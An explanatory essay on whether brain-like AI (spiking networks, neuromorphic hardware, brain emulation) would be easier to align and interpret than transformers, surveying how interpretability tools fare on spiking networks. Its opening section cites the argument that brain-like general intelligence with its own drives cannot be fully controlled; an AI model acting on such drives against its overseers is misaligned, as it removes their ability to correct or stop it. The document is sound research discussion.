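# Would Brain-Like AI Be Easier or Harder to Align and Interpret Than Transformers?

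## What "brain-like" means and what is being compared

Brain-like AI is a loose name for artificial systems that borrow some part of their design from animal nervous systems. The borrowing can be slight, such as units that signal in pulses, or thorough, such as a computer model of one individual's brain. The leading language models of 2026 are transformers, which borrow much less. Transformers are neural networks that process sequences with attention layers, and the people who build them only partly understand how they arrive at their answers. Whether a more brain-like design would help is important to both interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes, and alignment researchers, who try to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what its designers or users intend.

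*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) records the hope that AI with an architecture like ours might be easier to align with human values. But Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues from animals that general intelligence like theirs requires autonomy and drives of its own, so such an agent can't be completely controlled, even in principle. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "brain-like", which can refer to a machine's architecture or to its having drives of its own, and a machine could have either without the other.

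### How a transformer computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From each vector an attention layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position t, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to and including t. This gives one score per token. The layer converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the values. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, write the operation as

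o_t = Σ exp(q_t · k_s) v_s / Σ exp(q_t · k_s), with both sums running over s = 1, …, t.

If only two tokens are in view and their scores are 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88, which is e²/(e² + 1), and about 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, where each unit applies a simple function to the sum of its weighted inputs. After many layers, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

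The weights come from training. A program adjusts billions of them until the model's probabilities fit the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to favour some kinds of answer over others. The weights do not change in ordinary use. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in it at every step, but understanding those numbers is much harder because the solution to any given problem is spread over a great many continuous weights.

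### Five ways to resemble a brain

Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, part of an online textbook, explains why modellers can ignore the shape of the pulse: a given neuron's spikes all look roughly alike, so the information has to lie in whether and when they occur. A spiking neural network imitates this with units that send all-or-nothing pulses over time. The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell membrane as a capacitor that stores charge beside a resistor that lets it leak away:

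τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the leak resistance, and τ the time constant, which sets how fast the neuron loses charge. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value.

With τ = 20 milliseconds, a resting and reset value of 0, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of RI = 1.5, the voltage starting from rest follows V(t) = 1.5 × (1 − e^(−t/20)). It reaches the threshold when e^(−t/20) = 1/3, at t = 20 ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. The neuron then fires, the voltage resets, and the cycle repeats about 45 times a second. Doubling the input to RI = 3 shortens the time to threshold to about 8 milliseconds. With RI = 0.9, the voltage approaches 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the neuron never fires.

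An ordinary artificial unit also starts from a weighted sum of its inputs, as snnTorch's programming tutorial *The Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neuron* points out, but it passes the sum straight through its function and keeps no running total. The spiking unit retains past input for a short time and fires only when V reaches a threshold. A brief input that lifts V to 0.99 produces no output, while one that lifts it to 1.01 produces a full spike. Explaining such a network therefore requires accounting for timing and for inputs that almost trigger a spike, neither of which shows up in a single snapshot of its outputs.

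Brains are wired far more sparsely than a standard feed-forward layer, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. Even if each of those synapses joined a different pair of neurons in the block, they would cover under 4 percent of the possible one-way connections. Engineers can get a similar pattern without spikes by setting most of a network's weights to zero, and *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) describes such networks. Sparse wiring also differs from sparse activity, in which few units are active at once, however many connections they have.

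In neuromorphic hardware, the chip itself resembles the brain. A conventional computer fetches data from memory, calculates, and puts the result back. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), the researcher Oliver Rhodes describes an alternative that stores information next to the circuits that use it and leaves processors idle until a spike arrives. This is done mainly to save energy. The program on the chip need not be brain-like. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Intel's research chip. Their model uses a recurrent layer instead of attention to carry information along the text, and about 35 percent of the weights in its main matrices are zero. It is still a language model trained on text, and its units send graded 16-bit numbers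 rather than all-or-nothing spikes.

The fourth resemblance is in how a system learns and what drives it to act. Brains learn through plasticity, in which activity changes the strength or existence of connections, and they keep changing for life. They also have drives. Minai lists hunger, thirst and curiosity among animals' drives and calls language models passive by contrast. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, attributes learning to a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, and drives to a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. A human-level AI built on these principles without copying any person would be a brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). This definition doesn't require spikes or special chips. Conversely, brain-inspired chips can be used without this kind of learning. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural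 networks* (2024) reports that the first Loihi chip had a programmable learning engine in every core, but Abreu and colleagues used its successor to run an already trained model.

The last kind of brain-like system is a copy of a particular brain. It starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, often with synapse counts. A connectome cannot be run on its own. It shows how a nervous system is organised but not how it operates, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on simulated flies. Whole-brain emulation aims to reproduce how the brain operates as well. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may capture the writer's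 style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

A good emulation would reproduce the original brain's wiring, plasticity and drives, so it would be brain-like in several ways at once. Its hardware need not be brain-like, since ordinary graphics processors can already simulate insect-sized nervous systems.

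### Why one resemblance settles so little

The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels are the standard account of how descriptions of the same machine relate, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures it uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how a physical system carries them out. One of Marr's examples was the cash register. Its task is addition, so the order of the goods does not affect the bill. It might add in decimal or binary and be built from gears or transistors, and inspecting this mechanism would not show whether the shop's prices are fair.

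Spikes and neuromorphic chips belong to the implementation level. Sparse wiring mostly belongs there too, though it also limits which procedures a network can carry out. Learning and reward relate to the system's goal. An emulation copies the implementation, and its builders expect the procedures and goal to follow from it.

SpikingBrain2.0 shows that a model can keep most of its performance when its lower level changes. Pan and colleagues began with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer. They replaced its attention with a mixture of two kinds that need less computation, trained the new network to imitate the old one, and added a way to encode its activity as sparse trains of spikes. The new network kept on average more than 95 percent of the original's performance on general benchmarks, and switching to the spiking code lowered performance by a further 0.69 percent. Its signalling is a little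 like a brain's, but its skills come from a transformer, and it presumably also inherited any preferences that transformer acquired in training.

By contrast, we can learn a good deal about a network's behaviour from its training task before examining its internals. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, an older language model, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29. This is probably because "30" appears more often in text, and training rewarded the model for producing probable text. Training a spiking network on the same text would reward the same tendency.

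Inferring mechanism from behaviour is no safer. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, linked the connectome of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly. Since no animal has that brain in that body, the lifelike gait showed that the training had worked but was not evidence about fly biology.

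However, the levels can affect one another. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, which presents an early version with four levels, Marr (1976) called them only "nearly independent" and noted that the mechanisms in use depend on the available hardware. Rhodes says the same of neuromorphic chips, whose design restricts the algorithms they can run. Conventional hardware can also limit the use of brain-like procedures. Pan and colleagues left out the hard reset, which returns a neuron's voltage to its starting value, because it is poorly suited to training on graphics processors. A brain-like implementation may therefore favour brain-like procedures, but how strongly it does so has to be determined case by case.

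In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience could contribute, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) doubt that work at any single level will be enough for AI safety. Detailed simulation of the whole brain is probably many years away and wasteful of computing power. But researchers who borrow only the brain's objectives or algorithms may leave out the details that make it robust, and nobody yet knows which details those are.

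### The four measures

Mineault and colleagues sort safety problems into three categories from the AI company DeepMind. Robustness is safe behaviour on unexpected inputs, specification is getting a system to do what people mean, and assurance is being able to verify that it works as intended. A comparison with transformers needs slightly finer categories, because assurance covers both understanding a system and controlling it.

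Interpretability here means how well people can find faithful explanations of what a system does. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs. Giving the same output as the network is not enough, as the worm-driven fly example shows.

The source of a system's goals determines what it pursues and how far its designers can choose those goals. A transformer's goals come from its training text and from later training on preferred answers. A brain-like AGI would get its goals from built-in drives reshaped by experience, and an emulation would get them from the person it copies. Mineault and colleagues note that humans wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy would reproduce these faults along with the virtues.

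Predictability is how reliably a system's behavior in tested situations indicates its behavior in new ones. A system with good goals can still be unpredictable, because it can misread an unfamiliar situation.

Oversight is people's ability to monitor, test, correct and stop a system. It doesn't require interpretability, since an operator can switch off a machine that nobody understands. Interpretability doesn't guarantee oversight either, because a well-understood program may be impossible to recall once copies of it have spread.

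None of the four should be judged against perfection. Minai proposes "bounded alignment", meaning conduct that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is about what people expect of a well-behaved human or a trained animal. Transformers, the baseline here, do not always meet even that standard.

### How far each kind of system had got by late 2026

Spiking language models existed but trailed conventional ones. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 1.5 billion parameters in which each neuron can spike at most once per time window. They came close to conventional models on language understanding but were clearly worse at predicting text, and their energy use was estimated from spike counts, not measured on a chip. SpikingBrain2.0 is larger, at 5 billion parameters, but its neuromorphic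 results come from simulated hardware. Loihi 2 systems scale up to a billion neurons, but Abreu and colleagues had put only one block of their language model on a single chip when they checked it against the software version, and they estimated the full model's speed. Nobody had built a human-level system on the brain's principles of learning and motivation.

Copying had gone furthest in small animals. Complete connectomes existed for the nematode worm and for adult fruit flies of both sexes, and the male fly's included about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Hobbyists soon used the male fly's wiring to play video games. Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that no one has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. According to Zanichelli and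 colleagues, as of September 2025 no method had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved. The best human map covered about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

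## Which interpretability tools work on spiking networks

Most tools for working out what a network computes come from research on transformers and image classifiers, whose units pass continuous numbers to one another. Four features of spiking networks interfere with these tools, though how much depends on the tool. The signals are binary. The output jumps at the threshold, so it has no usable gradient. Each input takes several time steps to process, and every neuron carries a voltage between steps that can be only partly inferred from its spikes. None of the tools is fully reliable on transformers either, so their performance on spiking networks should be judged against their performance on transformers.

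### Linear probes and the timing of spikes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activity of one layer without changing the network. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations in a language model whether a sentence is in the past tense, the layer holds that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers.

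However, a layer can hold information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that language models encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters for behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. After a successful probe, researchers therefore still need an intervention to test whether the network uses the information.

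Before probing a spiking network, researchers have to decide which numbers to give the probe. The simplest choice is each neuron's spike count. Counts are enough if the network uses a rate code, in which only the number of spikes carries information, but not if it uses a timing code, in which their timing also matters. Over four time steps, a neuron can produce five counts, from 0 to 4, but 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Six of those patterns contain exactly two spikes, so all six have the same count. If the 16 patterns were equally likely, the pattern would carry 4 bits of information and the count only about 2. Over ten steps, there are 11 possible counts and 1,024 patterns.

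Spiking networks can learn to use the timing of spikes, which spike counts leave out. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) altered two datasets of spoken words encoded as spikes so that the counts carried no information. Models that used only firing rates then did no better than chance, while spiking networks did significantly better. Performance also dropped sharply when the spikes were reversed in time, which leaves every neuron's count unchanged. The results on the altered datasets show only that networks can use timing when counts carry no information. How much a network relies on timing when counts are also informative has to be measured for each network.

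Giving the probe every spike at every step solves only part of the problem. Suppose two neurons each fire once, in either step one or step two, and the answer depends on whether they fire in the same step. No weighted sum of their spikes separates the two cases where they do from the two where they don't, but a single leaky neuron can. Suppose each incoming spike adds 0.6 to that neuron's voltage, half the voltage leaks away between steps, and the threshold for firing is 1. Two spikes in the same step bring the voltage to 1.2, and the neuron fires. Two spikes in successive steps bring it to only 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and it does not fire. A linear probe on the two input neurons would miss information that the next neuron uses directly, though a probe one layer later would find it. Reading voltages as well as spikes would help, and in a software simulation they are all available.

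### Gradient attribution

Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Many of them use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Integrated gradients, a common version, moves in small steps from a baseline such as a black image to the real image and adds up the gradients on the way. In a smooth network the scores then sum to the total change in output:

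Σ A_i = F(x) − F(b)

Here A_i is the score of input i, F(x) is the output for the real input, and F(b) is the output for the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

Completeness guarantees that an attribution method's scores add up to the right total, but not that they explain the model's computation. Hu and colleagues cite tests in which attribution methods for ordinary networks produced convincing pictures that were only weakly related to that computation. Sawant and Krejčí add that an attribution map can show which inputs a model is sensitive to without explaining the mechanism.

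A spiking network loses even the sum. A neuron's output is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it has no slope at all. This would also make training impossible, since training uses gradients to decide how to adjust the weights. The usual way round it is a surrogate gradient. The network runs with its real thresholds, but when the training program works backwards through the network it replaces the missing slope with that of a smooth curve, for which *Temporal Conditioning Spiking Latent Variable Models of the Neural Response* (2023) lists triangular, rectangular and sigmoidal versions among others. With the S-shaped logistic function σ and a steepness of α, the surrogate slope is

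α σ(α(V − 1)) (1 − σ(α(V − 1)))

for a neuron with voltage V and a threshold of 1. If α = 10, a neuron at V = 0.99 has a surrogate slope of about 2.5, one at 0.7 has about 0.45, and one at 0 has almost none. The true slope is zero in all three cases. The surrogate lets training strengthen the inputs of neurons that nearly fired.

*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) justifies surrogate gradients for networks whose neurons fire at random, with a probability that rises with voltage. In these networks, the surrogate matches the slope of that probability. A neuron with a fixed threshold has no such probability, so its surrogate gradient describes a noisier network than the one that runs.

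This can make attribution miss most of a change in output, as a chain of two neurons shows. Neuron A fires if its input reaches 1. Neuron B has a threshold of 0.5 and fires whenever A does. As A's input rises from 0 to 2, B's output goes from 0 to 1. But B receives only 0 or 1, so its input is always 0.5 away from its threshold, where the surrogate slope for α = 10 is about 0.07. Integrated gradients multiply this slope by A's contribution, which is close to 1, and so account for about 7 percent of the real change in B's output.

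The error is smaller in practice but still large. In *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) trained small spiking transformers to sort photographs into ten classes, with 64.4 percent accuracy. The sum of the pixel scores from integrated gradients differed from the change in output by a median of 24 percent. They propose a gradient-free method that replaces the network's binary activity with random activity at the same average rate, gradually restores the real activity one image patch at a time, and credits each patch with the resulting change in output. These scores sum exactly to the total change. In six tests that deleted or restored patches in order of their scores, the method had the second-best average rank among ten methods. However, it needs far more computation, with one image taking 13,328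 runs of the network at the published settings, whereas integrated gradients took 64 steps.

Both approaches have earlier versions. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch, 2023) adapted the gradient methods. *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) avoided gradients by highlighting neurons whose spikes came close together. Kim and Panda's method produces a separate heatmap for each time step, which suits a network whose answer develops over time. Like the other methods, though, it shows where the important input is without explaining what the network does with it.

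### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test whether a network uses a component by changing that component's activity. Ablation sets the activity to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces it with the component's activity on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the three runs this requires. For example, a researcher could run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", recording its activations both times. The third run repeats the France prompt but uses one component's activation from the Italy run. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, that component carries information the answer depends on.

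*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls patching the main technique of its kind but notes that researchers have questioned the faithfulness of the resulting explanations. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results vary with the choice of prompts, the way of corrupting the input, the size of the component and the measure of success. Hu and colleagues also point to experiments in which later parts of a model partly made up for the loss of an attention head, to a degree that differed between inputs. They compare this with zebra finches, whose singing is disrupted immediately when one song region is suddenly silenced but recovers after permanent damage to that region. The effect of an intervention therefore reflects both the component's role and the rest of the system's reaction.

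Patching needs no gradients, so of all the transformer tools it should transfer most directly to spiking networks, but it is harder to decide what to patch. Suppose a neuron's voltage is just below its firing threshold and the patch inserts a spike from another run. If the experimenter leaves the voltage alone, the neuron has fired without resetting, which could not happen in the network by itself, and even a weak input can make it fire again at the next step. Replacing the neuron's spikes at every step avoids this problem, because its voltage affects other neurons only through its spikes, but then the experimenter can't tell which moment mattered. To test one moment, the experimenter has to patch the spike and the voltage together.

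Thresholds can also hide the effect of an ablation. A neuron with a threshold of 1 might receive four spikes in one step, each worth 0.4, which bring its voltage to 1.6. Removing any one spike leaves 1.2, so the neuron still fires and nothing changes downstream. Ablating the inputs one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, yet removing any two leaves 0.8 and silences the neuron. An ordinary unit would have passed on 1.2 instead of 1.6, so the experimenter would have seen a difference after the first ablation. Transformers have redundancy too, but here the output of a single neuron hides it completely. Testing pairs of neurons can help, but it takes much more computation, since a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 33.6 million pairs.

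### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a transformer are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is a pattern across many units and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it turns a vector of activations x into features f and then rebuilds the vector:

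f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder has many more features than activations, but it is trained to rebuild x accurately while keeping most features at zero. In one set made for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each autoencoder turns 768 activations into 24,576 features. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a word or topic.

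Features of this kind often affect behaviour, but their role depends on how the autoencoder was trained. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six language models, concentrating on those that respond to a single word. Deleting such a feature made the model significantly less likely to produce its word in 178 of 208 layer conditions. But the effect differed between three families of autoencoders. In one family, LlamaScope, the word's rank recovered to within twice its former value 96 to 98 percent of the time, while features from the other two were harder to replace. If the role of a single-word feature depends on the training recipe, the role of a "deception" feature probably does too.

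Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on a spiking network, but they would again have to choose between counts, spikes and voltages. An autoencoder that sees one step at a time can't represent a pattern across steps. One that sees four steps together has four times as many inputs, and if the number of features grows in proportion, its weight matrices become 16 times as large. Sparse firing also makes the autoencoder harder to score. In a spiking image classifier that averages 0.072 spikes per neuron over four steps, about 98 percent of all entries are zero, so an autoencoder that always returned zeros would get 98 percent of the entries right while missing every spike. Researchers would have to judge an autoencoder by how well it restores the spikes, or by whether the network still works when it runs on the reconstruction.

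### Circuit discovery

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. To find one, they can patch every component in turn and keep those with large effects, but this takes at least one run per component. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is a component's activation and m is a measure of the output. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that this method needs two forward runs and one backward pass instead of thousands of forward runs.

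The circuits that these methods find in transformers are less informative than they look. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to their task. In the median case, 89 percent of the circuit for a single example came from components that recurred in at least half of the examples, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but inconsistent, with only 4 percent of the circuit coming from recurring components. The choice of discovery method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did in this comparison. Two methods applied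 to the same task produced circuits with an overlap score of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method applied to two different tasks produced an overlap of 0.56.

A deeper problem is that there may be no single right circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible algorithms passed the standard causal tests. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers could accept this and require only that an explanation support correct predictions and interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits built from features rather than components have the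 same problem.

Spikes might remove a little of this ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues had to decide which ranges of a neuron's activity counted as true and which as false, whereas a spike either occurs or doesn't. But the choice between circuits would remain, and the fast search methods would get worse. These methods rely on the gradient, which in a spiking network is a surrogate. They also assume that effects grow smoothly with the size of a change, but a spike can only appear or disappear entirely. For the neuron that receives four spikes, the surrogate slope at a voltage of 1.6 is about 0.025, so the formula estimates an effect of about 0.01 for each spike and 0.04 for all four. Removing all four actually changes the output by 1. Averaging the gradient over a path, as Li and Subramani did, may reduce that error, but the chain of neurons A and B shows why it can't always remove it. Exact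 patching is slower but safer. If every time step counts as a separate part of the circuit, there are also several times as many parts to test.

### Functional ensembles in a spiking image classifier

Neuroscientists often can't intervene on thousands of neurons at will, so they have developed methods to infer structure from recordings. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (June 2026) applies one of these methods to a spiking version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The network has 11.2 million parameters and correctly classifies 72.18 percent of test images on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each neuron fires on average about 0.072 times per image, or roughly once every 14 images.

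The researchers showed the network 10,000 test images for four time steps each, recording 40,000 steps for every neuron. For pairs of neurons in consecutive layers, they measured how often both fired in the same step and compared this with a baseline made by randomly shifting the records in time. Between about 7 and 14 percent of pairs were significantly correlated, depending on the layers. A neuron's ensemble consists of its significantly and positively correlated partners in the previous layer.

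The number of ensemble members that fired together predicted the neuron's own firing, and knowing which members had fired did not significantly improve the prediction. The neuron stayed almost silent until enough members fired in the same step, usually 5 to 16 percent of the ensemble, and then its probability of firing rose steeply. These coincidences were rare, and neurons in the last layer reliably indicated the class of the image only during them. To check that learning was responsible, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. In the early and middle layers, the overall amount of correlation hardly changed, but this response pattern disappeared. The deepest layers no longer formed coherent ensembles.

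If these findings hold more widely, a spiking network would be easier to summarise, because a single number could replace thousands of separate inputs. However, the researchers concentrated on neurons whose responses already fitted the expected curve well, and a neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold will tend to produce such a curve anyway. They also used spike counts from 0 to 4 to measure how much a neuron reveals about the image's class, so they could have missed information in the pattern of spikes. Most importantly, the study leaves causal interventions to future work. An ensemble may include neurons that have no direct connection to the one it predicts and merely respond to the same parts of the image. Silencing the active members of an ensemble, and comparing the effect with that of silencing equally many other neurons, would show whether ensembles carry out the computation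 or only accompany it.

### Guaranteed explanations for small binary networks

A spike is either present or absent, which causes trouble for gradients but makes it possible to analyse a spiking network with logic. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) treat each spike as a true or false statement and analyse the whole network this way. They trained networks to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a single hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons. They restricted the weights to 0 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1, and used neurons without a leak.

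Kar and colleagues assign a variable to every neuron at every time step and write down exactly when it is true. Take a neuron with a threshold of 2 and three inputs, A, B and C, each with a weight of 1. Starting with no charge, the neuron fires if and only if A and B fire, or A and C, or B and C. If it still holds a charge of 1 from the previous step, one input is enough. They proved that the complete set of these statements reproduces the network's spiking exactly.

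With this model they can compute an abductive explanation, which is a set of pixel values that guarantees the network's output whatever the other pixels are, and that would lose this guarantee if any pixel were dropped. The program starts with all the pixels and removes them one by one. After each removal, a logic solver checks whether the remaining pixels still force the same output, and if they don't, the program puts the pixel back. The result can't include pixels that have no connection to the hidden layer. SHAP, a popular attribution method that treats the network as a black box, can include them, and on average they made up 47 percent of the pixels it marked as relevant.

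The guarantee took a lot of computing even at this size. For networks that distinguished only three digits, the original version of the program needed 6 to 11 hours per explanation. A version using integer arithmetic needed 3 to 8 minutes for these networks, and 16 minutes to an hour for networks that recognised all ten digits. Kar and colleagues argue that the method scales well with input size because the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. But each check can become much harder as neurons and time steps are added. They avoided timing codes for this reason, so the method is least developed for the codes that most distinguish spiking networks from ordinary ones. Their largest network has about 102,000 weights. The spiking ResNet has 110 times as many parameters, and each can take far more than three values.

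Even where the method works, its explanations may be hard to understand. For the ten-digit networks, they contained on average between 280 and 437 of the 784 pixels. Each explanation is a list of pixels proven sufficient for the answer, but it doesn't describe the steps from pixels to answer, which is what circuit researchers want to know. The method also doesn't require spikes. Kar and colleagues mention earlier work that computed the same kind of explanation for binary networks without spikes, and even for a network with real-valued weights. The advantage comes mainly from making everything binary, but a binary network needs many more units to reach the same accuracy.

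### Language models converted to spikes

The largest spiking language models avoid many of these problems because they started out as transformers. SpikingBrain1.0, which Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *SpikingBrain*, began as Qwen2.5-7B. Its successor is SpikingBrain2.0, the converted Qwen3-4B. In both, spikes are a way of writing down ordinary activations. The earlier model computes a threshold for each group of activations from their average size, divides every activation by it and rounds to a whole number:

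V_th = mean(|x|) / k

s = round(x / V_th)

The setting k controls how many spikes the model uses. With k = 2 and the activations 0.1, −0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, the average size is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.25, so the spike counts are 0, −2, 5 and 1. Multiplying the counts by the threshold gives 0, −0.5, 1.25 and 0.25, which are close to the original activations.

The model spreads each count over time only afterward. The simplest scheme uses one spike per unit, so a count of 256 takes 256 steps. A second scheme allows negative spikes and needs half as many steps. Bitwise coding needs only about eight, one for each binary digit. Timing matters in a bitwise code because 5 is 101 in binary and 3 is 011, so both produce two spikes, and a tool that only counted spikes would confuse them. But the designers chose the code, so anyone can decode it without error. Pan and colleagues call the time steps "virtual",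 and on a graphics processor the model skips them and works with the whole numbers directly. The neurons have no leak and keep no voltage from one word to the next.

The spikes are therefore a small obstacle, because probes, patching and sparse autoencoders can all work on the decoded numbers, much as they would on a transformer compressed by rounding. To compute gradients during training, SpikingBrain1.0 treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1. This is also an approximation, but it has no threshold where the slope vanishes.

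The other changes are more disruptive. Pan and colleagues replaced the attention in 35 of SpikingBrain2.0's 36 layers. Nine of these now use a sparse form of attention that looks at selected blocks of earlier text, and 26 use a form of linear attention, which in its basic version keeps a running summary:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t

o_t = q_t S_t

Researchers can read and alter the weights in an ordinary attention layer, but linear attention adds all earlier words into one matrix of fixed size. In basic linear attention, researchers can still calculate each word's share from the stored keys and values, but the shares are no longer positive weights that sum to one. SpikingBrain2.0 also divides the matrix into sections and updates only some of them for each word, which makes the shares harder to calculate. Tools that rely on attention patterns would need new versions for most layers.

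Even if the tools work on the converted model, earlier results from Qwen3-4B, such as a circuit or a trained sparse autoencoder, may not carry over. There is some reason to expect that many features survived, because the conversion kept most of the original weights and part of the retraining pushed the output of each new attention layer towards that of the layer it replaced. But the swap damaged the model so badly that it took retraining on about 3 billion tokens to recover most of its score on a general knowledge test, and several further stages of training followed. Similar scores don't show that the mechanisms are the same, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that circuits can be unstable even when the model hasn't changed.

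Models that learn with spikes from the start are a harder case. *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) describes language models with 194 million parameters that use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons throughout training. About 90 percent of the possible spikes in their encoder did not occur during training. These models have state that persists over time, and they depend on surrogate gradients. But they also keep a continuous residual stream, the running total to which a transformer's layers add their results. Researchers could apply probes and sparse autoencoders to that stream as they do in a transformer, although this would not explain what the spiking neurons contribute to it.

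Two searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no sparse autoencoder or circuit study of any spiking language model. Models converted from transformers would be easier to study first, because they can be compared with the originals. For example, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-4B, apply it unchanged to SpikingBrain2.0, and test whether it still reconstructs the activations and whether deleting a feature has the same effect in both models.

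## Whether sparse wiring and activity make a network readable

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate a network's concepts after training has mixed them. They can also try to train networks that mix concepts less, aiming for monosemanticity, in which each unit responds to one recognisable thing instead of several unrelated ones. Two features of brains, sparse wiring and sparse activity, might bring networks closer to this.

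### Few connections and few active units

In a sparsely wired network, spreading one concept over many units uses up scarce connections. Suppose three neurons detect that the text is inside quotation marks, and five later neurons use this information. If the signal travels through one channel, the network needs 3 + 5 = 8 connections. Spreading it over ten channels takes 80. A dense network has those 80 connections anyway, but in a network that can keep only a few weights, the extra connections leave fewer for other tasks.

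Sparse activity reduces accidental overlap between concepts. If two unrelated concepts each activate a random 50 of a layer's 100 units, they share 25 units on average. If each activates only 5, they share 0.25 units on average, and usually none. Later units can then detect either concept with little interference from the other.

Neither sparse wiring nor sparse activity guarantees monosemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to twenty unrelated things, each present in 0.1 percent of the text, is active only about 2 percent of the time but has no single meaning. A neuron with only four inputs can still combine four unrelated signals.

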